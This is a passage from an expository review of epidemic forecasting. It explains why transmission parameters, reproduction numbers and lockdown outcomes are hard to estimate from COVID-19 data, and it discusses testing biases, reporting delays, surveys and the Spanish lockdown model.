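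This makes a slow epidemic harder to learn from if the noise has a fixed size or is Poisson, because a slow epidemic produces fewer cases to count. But if the noise is proportional to the number of infectious people, the error rate in Melikechi and colleagues' statistical test doesn't depend on β or γ, so it is no higher near the threshold.

In their example with this proportional noise, a test using 60 days of complete counts has a 50% chance of missing a shift of ε = 0.064, the difference between an R0 of 3 and one of 2.2 or 6.7. They call these conditions "fairly generous" and describe the noise as 20% of new cases, but their formula uses 20% of everyone currently infectious, which is nearly as many people as catch the infection in a day. With noise of 20% of new infections, the same formula gives a 50% chance of missing the difference between 3 and about 2.8 or 3.3, so the ridge is real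 but shorter than their example suggests.

### What becomes clear, and when

Case, Young and Hébert-Dufresne (2023), in *Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time*, tracked how much a forecaster learns as an outbreak unfolds. For each quantity, such as R0, they compared how probable its true value was before and after seeing the data:

learning = average of log [ P(true value given the data) / P(true value beforehand) ]

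The average is taken over many simulated sets of noisy data. Zero means the data did not help, and a negative value means the data made the true value seem less likely. In the main example, the forecaster had to estimate β, γ and the initial susceptible share from daily tests with little noise.

While infections grew exponentially, the forecaster quickly found the growth rate but could not tell which combination of β, γ and susceptible share produced it. As growth slowed, the height and timing of the peak became clearer, although β did not. After the peak, infections declined at a rate that gradually approached γ, so the forecaster could finally estimate γ and rule out some of the remaining combinations.

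By the epidemic's peak, the true values of the growth rate, peak height and peak timing had become more than 20 times as probable as at the start. R0 and the final size were almost as hard to learn as the individual rates because both depend on the ratio β/γ, which varies along the ridge, while the growth rate is constant.

More testing early on would not have solved this. When Case and colleagues raised the number of observations before the peak from 10 to 40, they learned little more about β or R0. The same increase helped considerably when the observations covered more of the epidemic.

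They then varied the true transmission rate and susceptible share, each time using data up to the day after the peak. Milder outbreaks were harder to learn about, even though they usually took longer to peak and so gave more days of data. This is probably because a small outbreak uses up few susceptible people, so its curve bends less. The test's design may also explain part of the pattern, because 10 of the 35 combinations are below the epidemic threshold. In those, infections fall from the first day, so stopping the day after the peak leaves almost no data.

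Case and colleagues point out that the more a public health measure suppresses an epidemic, the harder it becomes to estimate the measure's effect.

### Infections that nobody measures

The problem is worse if some infections go undetected. Gallo, Frasca and colleagues (2022), in *Lack of practical identifiability may hamper reliable predictions in COVID-19 epidemic models*, studied a model in which some infectious people have no symptoms and never appear in the data. They looked for the change in parameters that moves the measured curves least, then checked how far that change moves the unmeasured ones.

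With one set of parameter values, the hidden curves moved only slightly more than the measured ones, so a forecaster could predict the asymptomatic cases without knowing the parameters well. With the worst set, the hidden curves moved about 28 times as much as the measured ones. When Gallo and colleagues fitted the model to artificial data generated with the worst set, two standard methods matched the measured curves well, but one greatly overestimated asymptomatic infections and the other greatly underestimated them.

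Gallo and colleagues found the same problem with real data from Italy's first COVID-19 wave. Their model divided people into nine groups, but official figures existed for only four: those isolating at home, those in hospital, detected recoveries and deaths. They ran the fit 500 times from different starting guesses and kept the 40 results with an error of at most 1.4%. All 40 closely matched the official figures, but their estimates of undetected infections varied widely. The 2020 preprint shows two equally good fits, one with almost no asymptomatic cases and one in which asymptomatic cases peak at 25,343. A government deciding whether to test people without symptoms would need to know which was right.

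### Recent tests of identifiability

In *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models*, Karami, Smirnova and colleagues (2026) divide the upper end of a parameter's confidence interval by the lower end to measure how well data determine the parameter. In their SIR simulations, early case counts were enough to estimate β if γ was already known. When both were unknown, the intervals widened, especially for γ. In models with an exposed stage, the upper end for γ was often at least ten times the lower end until the data included later phases of the epidemic. With short or noisy records, even narrow intervals sometimes missed the true value.

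Liyanage, Chowell and colleagues (2025), in *Structural and Practical Identifiability of Phenomenological Growth Models for Epidemic Forecasting*, were more optimistic. They tested several models on mpox, COVID-19 and Ebola data and found all of them practically identifiable. Most were growth models, which describe the shape of the case curve without representing transmission, but one was an SEIR model. However, their criterion is lenient. A parameter counts as weakly identifiable if its average error is up to ten times the noise in the data, so at 20% noise it could be off by 200% on average and still pass.

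The test also adds an independent random error to each data point, and these errors tend to cancel out over time. In a real epidemic, however, a few chance infections early on can shift the whole curve. Mattamira and Prosper Feldman (2025), in *Stochasticity and Practical Identifiability in Epidemic Models*, simulated such epidemics in a population of 1,000 and used independent noise to calculate regions that should contain the true β and γ 68% of the time. With 20% noise, the regions contained them in 74% of trials at an R0 of 14.3, but in only 1% at an R0 of 1.2. The usual test therefore underestimates uncertainty most severely near the threshold, at least in small populations. Mattamira and Prosper Feldman expect it to be adequate for fast epidemics in large populations.

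### How long it takes to tell growth from decline

The growth rate is the easiest quantity to estimate, but near the threshold even its sign can remain unclear for weeks. Suppose a forecaster counts an average of m cases a day for T days, the counts vary by Poisson chance, and the true growth rate r stays constant. The logarithm of each daily count then has a variance of about 1/m. Fitting a straight line through the logarithms gives an estimate of r with a variance of about

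12/(m·T³)

The forecaster can be reasonably confident that the epidemic is growing once the estimate is 1.96 standard errors above zero. If the estimate equals the true value, this takes

T = (46/(m·r²))^(1/3) days

With a five-day generation, r is (R − 1)/5. The table shows the time needed at 100 cases a day. Real counts usually vary more than Poisson counts, so the table also includes variances of 6 and 11 times the mean, the two levels Karami and colleagues used in their simulations.

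| True R | Growth rate per day | Poisson counts | Variance 6 times the mean | Variance 11 times the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.04 | 7 days | 12 days | 15 days |
| 1.1 | 0.02 | 10 days | 19 days | 23 days |
| 1.05 | 0.01 | 17 days | 30 days | 37 days |
| 1.02 | 0.004 | 31 days | 56 days | 68 days |

These times are still optimistic. After 31 days at R = 1.02, a forecaster has only about a 50% chance of detecting the growth, because the estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. Reaching an 80% chance takes 39 days, even with Poisson counts. Having 1,000 cases a day instead of 100 only shortens the 31 days to 14.

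The calculation also assumes that R stays at 1.02. Over a month or two, a holiday or a slight change in behaviour could easily push R below 1, and the forecaster would then be averaging over periods of growth and decline.

*Using digital traces to build prospective and real-time county-level early warning systems* (2022) describes an American early-warning system for COVID-19. The system labels rising cases in a county as an outbreak only if the probability that Rt is above 1 stays higher than 95% for at least two weeks. This prevents many false alarms, but if Rt is only slightly above 1, the probability may take weeks just to reach 95%.

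### When the growth rate is enough

The growth rate is much easier to estimate than R0, so perhaps forecasters should use it and ignore the ridge. *Speed and strength of an epidemic intervention* argues that researchers have underrated the growth rate. *Combining digital data streams and epidemic networks for real time outbreak detection* (2025) tests for growth directly in recent counts, which avoids the assumptions needed to convert a growth rate into a reproduction number.

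This is a good argument for short forecasts. All the pairs on a ridge produce nearly the same curve until the epidemic has infected a noticeable share of the susceptible population. In the simulated New York epidemic, only about 1% of people had been infected by day 80, so a forecast for the following week would hardly have depended on R0. Evidence from Spain also supports using growth rates. During the first two years of COVID-19, both the growth rate and the reproduction number signaled most waves of severe illness several weeks before case numbers did, according to *Instantaneous reproduction number and epidemic growth rate for predicting COVID-19 waves*.

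The growth rate is not enough to predict the final size or the effect of an intervention. The following three epidemics all grow by 0.14 per day. Their R0 values are the true one in Melikechi and colleagues' simulation and the two most extreme estimates:

| R0 | Average infectious period | Final size without measures | After a 60% cut in transmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.88 | 6 days | 76% | Infections halve every 18 days |
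| 3 | 14 days | 94% | Infections double every 50 days |
| 5.01 | 29 days | 99% | Infections double every 20 days |

A measure that reduces β by 60% lowers the growth rate by 0.6·β, so it ends the first epidemic, where β is largest, but only slows the other two. Predicting the measure's effect therefore requires β, but the forecaster knows only β − γ.

Mattamira and Prosper Feldman found 100 pairs of rates that fitted the same case data about equally well. When they applied a 60% cut in transmission to each pair after one week, the predicted reduction in total cases ranged from slight to almost 75%.

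Uncertainty about the infectious period matters even more for the final size near the threshold. If infections grow at a rate of only 0.01 per day, and the infectious period could again be anything from 6 to 29 days, then R0 is between 1.06 and 1.29, and the final size is between 12% and 41% of the population.

The most direct remedy is to estimate the infectious period separately, for example from clinical studies. With a growth rate of 0.14 per day, knowing γ to within 10% narrows R0 to between 2.8 and 3.2. Melikechi and colleagues recommend focusing on γ because it depends mainly on the pathogen, while β also depends on how people behave. However, γ is not entirely fixed, since isolating patients sooner shortens the time they can infect others.

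Measuring more than daily new cases also helps identify an epidemic's parameters. Karami and colleagues estimated the recovery rate much better when they added the numbers of currently infectious and recovered people. Gallo and colleagues prove that, in their framework, measuring another variable or learning one parameter from elsewhere can never make the remaining parameters harder to identify. Testing a sample of the population for antibodies is the obvious way to measure asymptomatic infections, but such surveys may not exist early in an outbreak.

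## How does partial testing distort the estimate of growth?

Partial testing causes several systematic errors in case counts, which, unlike random noise, do not average out as data accumulate. Ascertainment, the share of infections that testing and reporting record, was often below half for COVID-19. It changes when laboratories add capacity, officials change who can be tested, or people lose interest in testing. If the share rises fast enough, recorded cases grow while infections fall, and more data of the same kind make the forecaster more confident in the wrong answer.

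### Constant and changing detection

Suppose that testing records a share p of all infections. Recorded cases are then p times infections, and their growth rate is

observed r = true r + d(ln p)/dt

If p is constant, the last term is zero, so recorded cases grow exactly as fast as infections, whether p is 5% or 90%. A constant share also cancels out of the usual estimate of the effective reproduction number, which divides today's cases by a weighted average of earlier ones:

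Rt = C(t) / [w₁·C(t−1) + w₂·C(t−2) + …]

Here C is the daily case count, and each weight w is the probability that one infection leads to the next after that many days.

When the share of infections detected changes, recorded cases grow at a different rate from infections. If detection rises from 10% to 12% of infections over 14 days, it adds ln(1.2)/14, or 0.013 per day, to the growth rate of recorded cases. With a generation time of five days and a true R of 0.97, infections decline at a rate of 0.006 per day, but recorded cases grow at 0.007 per day and R appears to be about 1.035. Over the two weeks, infections fall by 8% while recorded cases rise by 10%.

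| Rise in detection over 14 days | Added to r, per day | Added to R |
|---|---|---|
| From 10% to 10.5% | 0.003 | 0.02 |
| From 10% to 12% | 0.013 | 0.07 |
| From 10% to 15% | 0.029 | 0.14 |
| From 10% to 20% | 0.050 | 0.25 |

The bias cannot last forever, because detection cannot exceed 100%. If detection starts at 10%, its rise can add 0.013 per day to the estimated growth rate for about six months at most. A sudden change in detection distorts the estimate more, but for a shorter time. If detection doubles overnight, the estimate of Rt also doubles, then returns to the true value as the older, lower counts drop out of the average.

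### When a constant share still matters

If testing finds a constant share of infections, that share cancels out of the growth rate, but not out of the estimate of how many people are already immune. Suppose that 5% of a population have been confirmed as cases, R0 is 1.5 and immunity lasts. If testing finds one infection in four, 20% of people have been infected and R is 1.5 × 0.8, or 1.2. If it finds one in ten, 50% have been infected and R is 0.75. The epidemic peaks when a third of the population has been infected, which happens at 8.3% confirmed cases if testing finds one infection in four and at 3.3% if it finds one in ten.

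Current case counts would show whether an unrestricted epidemic has passed its peak, but not if restrictions were holding infections down. The forecaster would then need to know how many people are immune to predict whether infections will grow again once the restrictions end.

Trejo and Hengartner (2021), in *A modified Susceptible-Infected-Recovered model for observed under-reported incidence data*, calculate what happens when a forecaster fits the SIR model to raw counts. Early on, the estimate of the transmission rate β is nearly unbiased. Later it is too low by a factor of

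s / (1 − p + p·s)

where s is the true susceptible share. In the example with 5% confirmed cases, β comes out 16% too low if testing finds one infection in four and 47% too low if it finds one in ten. Trejo and Hengartner warn that officials could therefore declare an epidemic under control too soon. But the error can also make a forecast too pessimistic. The model still matches current growth, and because it counts too few immune people, it predicts that growth will continue for too long.

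Some forecasters correct for partial testing by assuming that a fixed share of infections is detected. *Modeling COVID-19 Latent Prevalence to Assess a Public Health Intervention* (Turk, Chou and colleagues, 2020) divided all cumulative case counts in North Carolina by 0.14. This makes the estimated epidemic about seven times as large but leaves its growth rate unchanged. With cases doubling every four days, as they were by early April 2020, a sevenfold increase equals about 11 days of growth. The correction does not account for changes in the share detected, which were likely in the first weeks of a new disease.

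### Late reports

Cases take time to reach the statistics, so the latest counts are always incomplete. Epidemiologists call this right truncation. It has the same effect as falling detection, because the share of cases already reported is lower for more recent days. If counts from a week ago are complete but yesterday's are 80% complete, the missing reports lower the estimated growth rate over that week by 0.032 per day, and a true R of 1.05 looks like 0.89.

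Even complete case counts lag behind transmission. If infections are reported ten days after they occur and R is rising by 0.01 a day, a forecaster who ignores the delay will estimate R at 0.95 on the day it reaches 1.05.

A change in the reporting delay is harder to notice. If laboratories fall five days further behind over 20 days, they report only 15 days' worth of cases, and daily counts are 25% too low. Once the backlog stops growing, counts jump back up, which looks like a new wave.

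### Full laboratories

When laboratories reach their limit, recorded cases level off while infections continue to rise. Suppose that a city can run 10,000 tests a day, that 9,000 uninfected people with coughs want one every day, and that everyone has the same chance of getting one. The number of infected people who want a test doubles every 17 days, which corresponds to an R of 1.2:

| Infected people seeking a test per day | Recorded cases per day | Share of tests positive |
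|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 2,000 | 1,818 | 18% |
| 10,000 | 5,263 | 53% |
| 20,000 | 6,897 | 69% |

The first doubling of infections raises recorded cases by 82%, so the bias is still small. The last doubling raises them by only 31%, which makes R appear to be 1.08. In this example, the limit on testing can hide growth but cannot make recorded cases fall. They would fall if a wave of ordinary colds led more uninfected people to seek tests, leaving fewer for infected people. A shortage of tests can also speed up transmission, because people who do not know they are infected may not isolate.

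### False positives

If a laboratory runs 100,000 tests a day and wrongly reports one in 1,000 uninfected people as positive, it adds about 100 false cases a day. This background does not grow with the epidemic, so it pulls the estimated growth rate towards zero:

observed r = true r × true positives / all positives

If testing finds 100 true positives a day and a constant 100 false ones, an R of 1.1 looks like 1.05. A constant number of false positives therefore weakens a trend but cannot reverse it, whereas a growing number can. Suppose that R is 0.95 and the number of tests doubles in five weeks without finding any more infections. False positives then grow by 2% a day while true positives shrink by 1% a day, and when the two are equal in number, R appears to be 1.02.

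False positives are unlikely to have changed England's estimated growth much in summer 2020. Riley, Ainslie and colleagues (2021), in *Resurgence of SARS-CoV-2*, report on REACT-1, a survey that sent swab kits to random samples of people in England. In July and August 2020, only 54 of its 161,560 swabs were positive, so even if all 54 were false, the error rate was only about one in 3,000. At that rate, 100,000 routine tests a day would produce about 33 false positives, while routine testing was recording about 800 cases a day. This comparison assumes that the routine laboratories were about as accurate as the survey's.

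The tests also miss some infections. Riley and colleagues put the sensitivity of a throat and nose swab at 70% to 80%, but the missed infections hardly affect the trend if the sensitivity stays constant.

### How much changes in testing shift the estimates

Pitzer, Chitwood and colleagues simulated an epidemic in a population of one million, with transmission falling on day 50 (*The impact of changes in diagnostic testing practices on estimates of COVID-19*, 2020). At first, 10% of cases were tested, and results took 6.6 days on average. With constant testing, the estimates of Rt were unbiased after the first few days, although they were two to four days late in falling below 1. When the share of cases tested changed abruptly, the estimates were temporarily wrong by up to a factor of two.

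In the simulation, running more tests did not bias the growth estimate if the proportion of infected people who were tested stayed the same. The share of tests that come back positive can help show whether that proportion changed, but not whether reporting delays did. It also depends on the reporting of negative results, which was erratic. In California, reported negative tests rose more than eightfold on 13 March 2020 without a corresponding rise in positive tests.

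Riley and colleagues estimated R in England for 19 June to 11 August 2020 from a random survey and from routine case counts. The survey gave an R of 0.85 (range 0.79 to 0.90), which implies a shrinking epidemic, while routine cases gave 1.05 (range 1.02 to 1.07), which implies a growing one. The ranges are too far apart for random noise to be a plausible explanation. They attribute the difference to test capacity, which nearly doubled over the period.

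More testing explains the direction of the difference but probably not its full size. Detection would have had to rise more than fivefold over 53 days to produce the gap of 0.032 per day between the two growth rates. A doubling adds only 0.013 per day. Timing may account for some of the rest. Infections reached their lowest point around 20 July according to the survey, so both values of R average over a decline and the start of a rise. The survey also took no swabs between 7 and 24 July. In the last survey round of the period, which began on 24 July, the survey and routine cases both indicated growth, with R at 1.34 and 1.18 respectively.

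Sherratt, Abbott and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring surveillance data biases when estimating the reproduction number*, applied the same model to cases, hospital admissions and deaths in seven English regions. In the North East and Yorkshire, R fell below 1 on 1 April 2020 according to admissions but only on 22 April according to cases. For England as a whole, the R from cases was on average 14% higher than the R from deaths over 78 days that summer. With a gap of that size, an R of 0.9 from deaths would correspond to an R of about 1.03 from cases.

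Some of this difference may be real. People under 50 rose from 24% of confirmed cases in late March to 77% in late August, and young people rarely die of COVID-19. Infections could have been growing among the young while declining among the old, in which case the two estimates describe different groups. *Estimates of regional infectivity of COVID-19 in the United Kingdom* also compares several data sources, but concludes that they gave similar values of Rt after the first peak, with no systematic bias in the estimates from cases.

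### Adjusting for the number of tests

The obvious correction is to include the number of tests in the model. Goldstein, Wakefield and Minin (2022), in *Incorporating testing volume into estimation of effective reproduction number dynamics*, assume that detection is proportional to the number of tests. They simulated 100 epidemics for each of three patterns of testing and compared their model with two that ignore tests. In the three examples shown in detail, their model's 95% intervals contained the true Rt in all 16 weeks. The intervals from EpiEstim, a widely used program that treats recorded cases as if they were all infections, contained it in six to nine of the 16 weeks.

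They then applied the models to 15 Californian counties. For San Diego, the more elaborate model without tests estimated that R was above 1 for the whole period before January 2021, while their model, which includes tests, estimated that it was below 1 for part of that time. The models also differ in other ways, so testing may not explain all of the difference.

The simulations favour the model because they generate cases by the rule it assumes, which is that twice as many tests find twice as many infections. Real laboratories may use extra tests on people who are less likely to be infected. If twice as many tests find no more infections, the model's estimate of infections halves. Pitzer and colleagues' simulations show that unadjusted counts are correct in this situation. Forecasters therefore need to know who receives the extra tests as well as how many there are.

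Baunez, Degoulet and colleagues (2023), in *Correcting the reproduction number for time-varying tests*, propose a different adjustment and conclude that R understated the return of COVID-19 in France. Their "acceleration index" divides the share of tests that are positive today by the average share since the start of the data. The index exceeds 1 whenever today's share is above that average, which can happen even while an epidemic is declining from a high peak. It therefore cannot show whether R was above or below 1.

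### Guidance on estimating Rt

The standard guidance, *Practical considerations for measuring the effective reproductive number, Rt* (Gostic, McGough and colleagues, 2020), advises forecasters to find out how the data were collected and to flag estimates as possibly biased for a few weeks after any known change in testing. Forecasters should correct the most recent counts for missing reports or leave them out. If they average over several days, they should assign the result to the middle of that period, because assigning it to the last day makes the estimate lag.

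Gostic and colleagues also warn that standard methods give intervals for the reproduction number that are too narrow, even if detection is constant, because they assume that every infection is in the data. Near the threshold, an interval may therefore lie entirely above or below 1 when the evidence does not justify excluding 1.

The method behind EpiEstim works only with complete data on infections, which forecasters rarely have. Gostic and colleagues tested it on such data, found that it tracked R accurately, and recommend it for estimates in near real time. Goldstein and colleagues tested it on partial case counts and advise against using it when recorded cases do not reflect infections.

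### Random surveys

A survey that tests a random sample of the population avoids most of these problems, because the number of people tested does not depend on who feels ill or can get an appointment. *Inferring community transmission of SARS-CoV-2 in the United Kingdom* (McCabe, Danelian and colleagues, 2024) estimated R from the Office for National Statistics' household infection survey alone. Its estimates explained up to 77% of the variation in the government's estimates, depending on the country and the measure, and showed changes in trend earlier. The government's estimates combined up to 14 models, two of which used the same survey, so the comparison is not fully independent.

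Surveys need very large samples when infections are rare. REACT-1 processed 2.5 million swabs between May 2020 and March 2022, an average of 6,236 per day of sampling, according to *A Bayesian model for repeated cross-sectional epidemic prevalence survey data* (2025). At the lowest prevalence it recorded, 0.04%, a day's swabs contain two or three positives. This is why the range for R in the round that began on 24 July 2020 ran from 0.93 to 1.83.

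Who responds can also bias a survey. The response rate in REACT-1 fell from 31% to 22% over its first four rounds, and in the fourth only 11% of people aged 18 to 24 took part. The researchers corrected for age and area but could not correct for unknown differences between people who returned a swab and those who did not.

Surveys also lag slightly, because they count everyone who currently tests positive. If people test positive for ten days and infections switch from growth to an equally fast decline, the number of positives peaks about five days after new infections do.

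A smaller survey can help correct the routine data. *Improving local prevalence estimates of SARS-CoV-2 infections using a causal debiasing framework* describes such a correction for local areas, and its Rt estimates generally agreed with those of a separate model from Imperial College London. But the correction needs a survey that is still running, and the Office for National Statistics paused its survey in March 2023, a year after routine community testing had ended.

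### Antibody surveys

Antibody surveys measure how many people have already been infected, so comparing them with case counts can show what share of infections testing detected. *Integrative modelling of reported case numbers and seroprevalence reveals time-dependent test efficiency* makes this comparison for the first COVID-19 wave and estimates that testing detected 10% to 40% of infections at the beginning of March and 25% to 50% in April and May. If the share rose from 25% to 37.5%, the midpoints of those ranges, over six weeks, the rise would have added about 0.05 to the estimate of R.

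The ranges are wide enough to include no change or a much larger one. Test errors add further uncertainty when few people have had the disease. If 3% of a sample test positive and the test is wrong for 1% of uninfected people, about 2% of the sample have had the infection. If it is wrong for 3%, perhaps nobody has. The Wire Science's *Explained*, a review by statisticians and epidemiologists, notes that the results of a controversial Stanford antibody study depended on assumptions about the test's accuracy.

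Even a good correction may not be precise enough near the threshold. *Fast, Frequentist Estimation of Epidemic Reproduction Numbers* (2026) takes detection shares from CovidEstim, a model that uses antibody data, and compares the resulting Rt estimates with CovidEstim's. In a number of American counties, the two estimates were always within 0.1 of each other, but a difference of 0.1 can separate a shrinking epidemic (Rt of 0.95) from a growing one (Rt of 1.05). The agreement also does not show that the detection shares were right, because both methods used the same ones.

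### Hospital admissions and deaths

Hospital admissions depend less on the supply of tests than case counts do, but they come later and mostly reflect infections in older people. In Sherratt and colleagues' data for England, people under 45 never made up more than 12.8% of COVID-19 admissions, so an outbreak among students would hardly have appeared at first. Hospitals can also fill up. *Quantifying social distancing arising from pandemic influenza* describes how hospitals in Sydney turned away patients at the peak of the 1919 influenza epidemic. The admission figures levelled off, as case counts do when laboratories are full.

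Deaths lag even further behind, and the share of patients who die changes over time and is hard to estimate. *Estimating Epidemic Rate Parameters* (2026) examines the usual method, which divides recent deaths by earlier admissions. After the first Omicron surge, the share of hospital patients who died fell, but the method's estimates jumped to 50% above the true values.

### Wastewater

Infected people shed virus into the sewers whether or not they get tested. The concentration of virus in wastewater does not directly give the number of infections, but estimating R does not require that number. *Bayesian sequential approach to monitor COVID-19 variants through test positivity rate* estimates R from wastewater in Davis, California, and notes that the results should be similar if the whole series is multiplied by a different constant.

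However, only a constant factor cancels out of the growth estimate. If a new variant makes people shed 20% more virus and replaces the old one within 14 days, it adds 0.013 per day to the estimated growth rate, the same as the rise in detection from 10% to 12%. Rain that dilutes the sewage lowers the estimate. People also shed virus for many days, which makes the turning point harder to locate.

### Correcting for delays

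To correct for late reports, forecasters estimate how many cases are still missing, a step known as nowcasting. If two-day-old counts are usually 80% complete, they divide them by 0.8. This works as long as delays follow their usual pattern. If a backlog at a busy laboratory leaves the count only 70% complete, the corrected count is 12.5% too low. When growth is measured over a week, that error is enough to make an R of 1.05 look like 0.95.

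Forecasters must also estimate when the reported people were infected. Gostic and colleagues show that subtracting a random delay from each report date blurs the curve a second time and hides sudden changes. They prefer methods that reverse the original blurring or model the delay directly, though these need an accurate distribution of delays. *Bayesian back-calculation and nowcasting for line list data during the COVID-19 pandemic* goes back only to the start of symptoms, because the Massachusetts records did not include infection dates. Estimating those dates would have meant relying on incubation periods from other studies.

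Current practice combines automatic corrections with human checks. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publish weekly estimates of Rt for COVID-19 and influenza. According to *A vision for estimation of the instantaneous reproductive number*, published in January 2026, CDC staff monitor the total number of medical visits that each data system reports. If a software failure or cyberattack has interrupted reporting, they withhold the estimate for that area or remove the faulty values and use the model to fill the gap.

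The same paper describes models that combine wastewater with hospital data, so that one source can compensate when the other fails. These models can be inaccurate if the two sources disagree for a long time. Near the threshold, one source may show growth while the other does not, as happened with the survey and the case counts in England in 2020.

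## How did the same COVID-19 data support opposite conclusions?

In late March 2020, Spain's case counts were consistent with a lockdown that would end the epidemic and also with one that would only slow it down. In later models of school closures, slight changes in the assumptions changed schools from the main cause of the epidemic to a minor one. Being near a critical threshold partly explains both results, as the researchers in each case argued, but much of the conflict came from missing information.

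### A model of Spain's lockdown

The Spanish forecast comes from Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic cannot be precisely forecast*, the published version of the study that compares epidemics to the weather. They added a fourth group to the SIR model: confined people, who are susceptible but stay at home and cannot catch the infection. Susceptible people enter confinement at a rate q per day. They leave it at a rate p, because they have essential jobs or stop following the rules. The SIR equations for infectious and removed people stay the same. With c for the confined share of the population, the other two are:

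ds/dt = −β·s·i − q·s + p·c

dc/dt = q·s − p·c

As long as few people have caught the infection, the flows into and out of confinement eventually balance. A share p/(p + q) of the population then remains exposed, and the reproduction number settles at

R0·p/(p + q)

The lockdown ends the epidemic if this number is below 1. If it is above 1, the lockdown only slows the growth in infections, which continues until the epidemic runs out of susceptible people.

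### Why the curve bends either way

After t days of lockdown, infections grow at the rate

r(t) = β·[p + q·exp(−(p + q)·t)] / (p + q) − γ

This rate is the slope of the curve on a logarithmic plot. It starts at β − γ and falls throughout the lockdown, whether or not it ever drops below zero. A bend in the curve is therefore no evidence that the lockdown is strong enough. The outcome depends on the slope's final value, and early counts contain little information about that.

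The median values from the Spanish fit are β = 0.425, γ = 0.021, q = 0.062 and p = 0.007, all per day. They describe a lockdown that fails. Changing only q and p gives a lockdown that succeeds but looks almost the same at first:

| | Failing lockdown | Successful lockdown |
|---|---|---|
| Entry rate q | 0.062 | 0.060 |
| Exit rate p | 0.007 | 0.0018 |
| Share of people exposed in the long run | 10.1% | 2.9% |
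| Growth rate after 18 days | 0.13 per day | 0.13 per day |
| Growth rate in the long run | +0.022 per day | −0.009 per day |
| Reproduction number in the long run | 2.05 | 0.59 |

Over the first 18 days, the numbers of infectious people in the two epidemics differ by at most 1.2%. After 60 days, the epidemic with the failing lockdown has about twice as many infectious people as the other, and after 120 days about 13 times as many.

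The date of the peak is just as sensitive. Setting r(t) to zero gives the number of days from the start of the lockdown to the peak:

t = ln( β·q / [γ·(p + q) − β·p] ) / (p + q)

With the Spanish values of β, γ and q, the peak comes at 62 days if the exit rate is 0.002 and at 87 days if it is 0.003. At 0.0033 the bracket is negative and the lockdown never produces a peak.

### A 26% chance of success

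Castro and colleagues fitted this model to Spain's official counts of active cases, daily recoveries and daily deaths from 1 to 29 March 2020. They dated the start of the lockdown to 11 March, when schools and universities closed. In the posterior distribution, the lockdown had a 26% chance of ending the epidemic and a 74% chance of only slowing it.

The model was also fitted to each Spanish region. It matched past counts well everywhere, but its forecasts were most uncertain for the regions closest to the threshold. In several other regions, the first lockdown had almost no chance of success.

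The fitted rates imply an R0 of about 20 and an infectious period of 48 days, which are unrealistic for COVID-19. The period is so long because the model treats people as infectious until official statistics record their recovery or death. Castro and colleagues call such values "effective", meaning they reproduce the curve without describing the biology of the disease. The growth rates are more trustworthy than the reproduction numbers. With a more realistic infectious period of five days, long-run growth of 0.022 per day would correspond to a reproduction number of 1.11 instead of 2.05, so the median forecast was closer to the threshold than it appears.

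The 26% also depends on the prior assumptions. Castro and colleagues treated all values of p and q from 0 to 5 per day as equally likely. If R0 is 20, a lockdown succeeds only if p is less than about a nineteenth of q, and these priors give that a chance of less than 3% before any data are included. The case counts then rule out most large values of p. But a forecaster who expected most Spaniards to stay at home would have given more weight to small values of p and calculated a higher chance of success from the same counts.

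Other models would have predicted success with certainty. Logistic and Gompertz curves, which forecasters often fit to case counts, always level off. In a model by Maier and Brockmann, people who enter quarantine never leave it. This amounts to setting p to zero, so even a very weak quarantine eventually stops the epidemic. Castro and colleagues point out that such models cannot represent a lockdown that slows an epidemic without halting it. They add that modellers who made very precise forecasts with one such model had to revise them when new data arrived.

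### Would perfect data have helped?

Castro and colleagues argue that the uncertainty "is not due to wrong or incomplete data". To test this, they generated artificial case counts from their own equations, using the median Spanish values and no noise. With those values, the lockdown fails. They then fitted the model to the growth phase of this artificial epidemic, and the fit still gave the lockdown a 3% chance of success.

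This result is weaker than it sounds, because most of the doubt in the Spanish forecast came from noise in the data. The fit to real data that produced these values gave a 26% chance of success, and removing the noise lowered it to 3%.

The remaining 3% probably comes from the fitting method. The method treats the amount of noise as unknown and estimates it along with the rates. Its prior for the noise keeps the estimate above zero even if the model matches every count exactly. With n perfectly matching counts, the typical estimate is

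σ ≈ √(0.02/n)

For 30 daily counts this is 2.6%. The fit therefore treats perfect data as if they had 2.6% errors, more than the 1.2% that separates the failing lockdown from the successful one in the table above.

Someone who knew that the counts were exact could calculate all four rates. Dividing daily recoveries and deaths by active cases gives γ, growth before the lockdown then gives β, and the shape of the bend gives p and q. So the outcome is predictable in principle, even using only data from the growing phase.

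The warning is justified in practice because no country counts its COVID-19 cases to within 2.6%, and errors of that size are enough to hide the difference between success and failure. Castro and colleagues also found that adding more days of data did not always narrow the forecast.

Other experts broadly agreed. Claus Wilke and Carl Bergstrom titled their 2020 commentary on the study *Predicting an epidemic trajectory is difficult*. In Physics World's *Public should be informed of uncertainties in model predictions of COVID-19 spread*, Manrubia, a co-author of the study, said that predictions in the media had been "getting out of hand". In the same article, the epidemiologist David Dowdy said that no COVID-19 model should make projections more than a few weeks ahead. Samir Bhatt, a disease modeller at Imperial College London, said the unpredictability was not new but thought it useful to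 draw attention to it during the crisis.

### Did the first lockdown work?

The number of active cases in Spain peaked around 18 April. By then the government had tightened the lockdown by closing all non-essential businesses for two weeks from 30 March, so the original forecast could not be properly tested. Castro and colleagues think the closure may have been important in stopping the epidemic, but other data suggest that infections were already falling when the closure began.

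Active cases are a late indicator. They include everyone who has tested positive and has not yet recovered or died, so they keep rising as long as new cases outnumber recoveries and deaths. Redondo-Bravo, Sierra Moros and colleagues (2020) instead sorted 218,652 confirmed cases by the day symptoms began, in *The first wave of the COVID-19 pandemic in Spain*. The daily count peaked on 20 March and then fell steadily. Symptoms take about five days to appear, so infections probably peaked around 15 March, two weeks before the government closed businesses.

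These dates are approximate. When a patient's record did not say when symptoms began, Redondo-Bravo and colleagues assumed they began six days before diagnosis. At the height of the epidemic, Spain also prioritized testing severe cases and essential workers, which could have made the number of confirmed cases fall before the true number did. But hospital and intensive care admissions, which depend less on testing policy, peaked around 24 March, still before the closure.

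The Spanish government tightened the lockdown because reported cases were still rising towards the end of March, according to *Joint Analysis of the Epidemic Evolution and Human Mobility*. In *Chasing the ghost of infection past*, Santamaría and Hortal (2020) put the typical delay from infection to testing in Spain at 12 days, about half of it before symptoms began. Cases reported up to 29 March therefore mostly reflect infections up to 17 March, six days after schools closed and two days after the national lockdown took effect.

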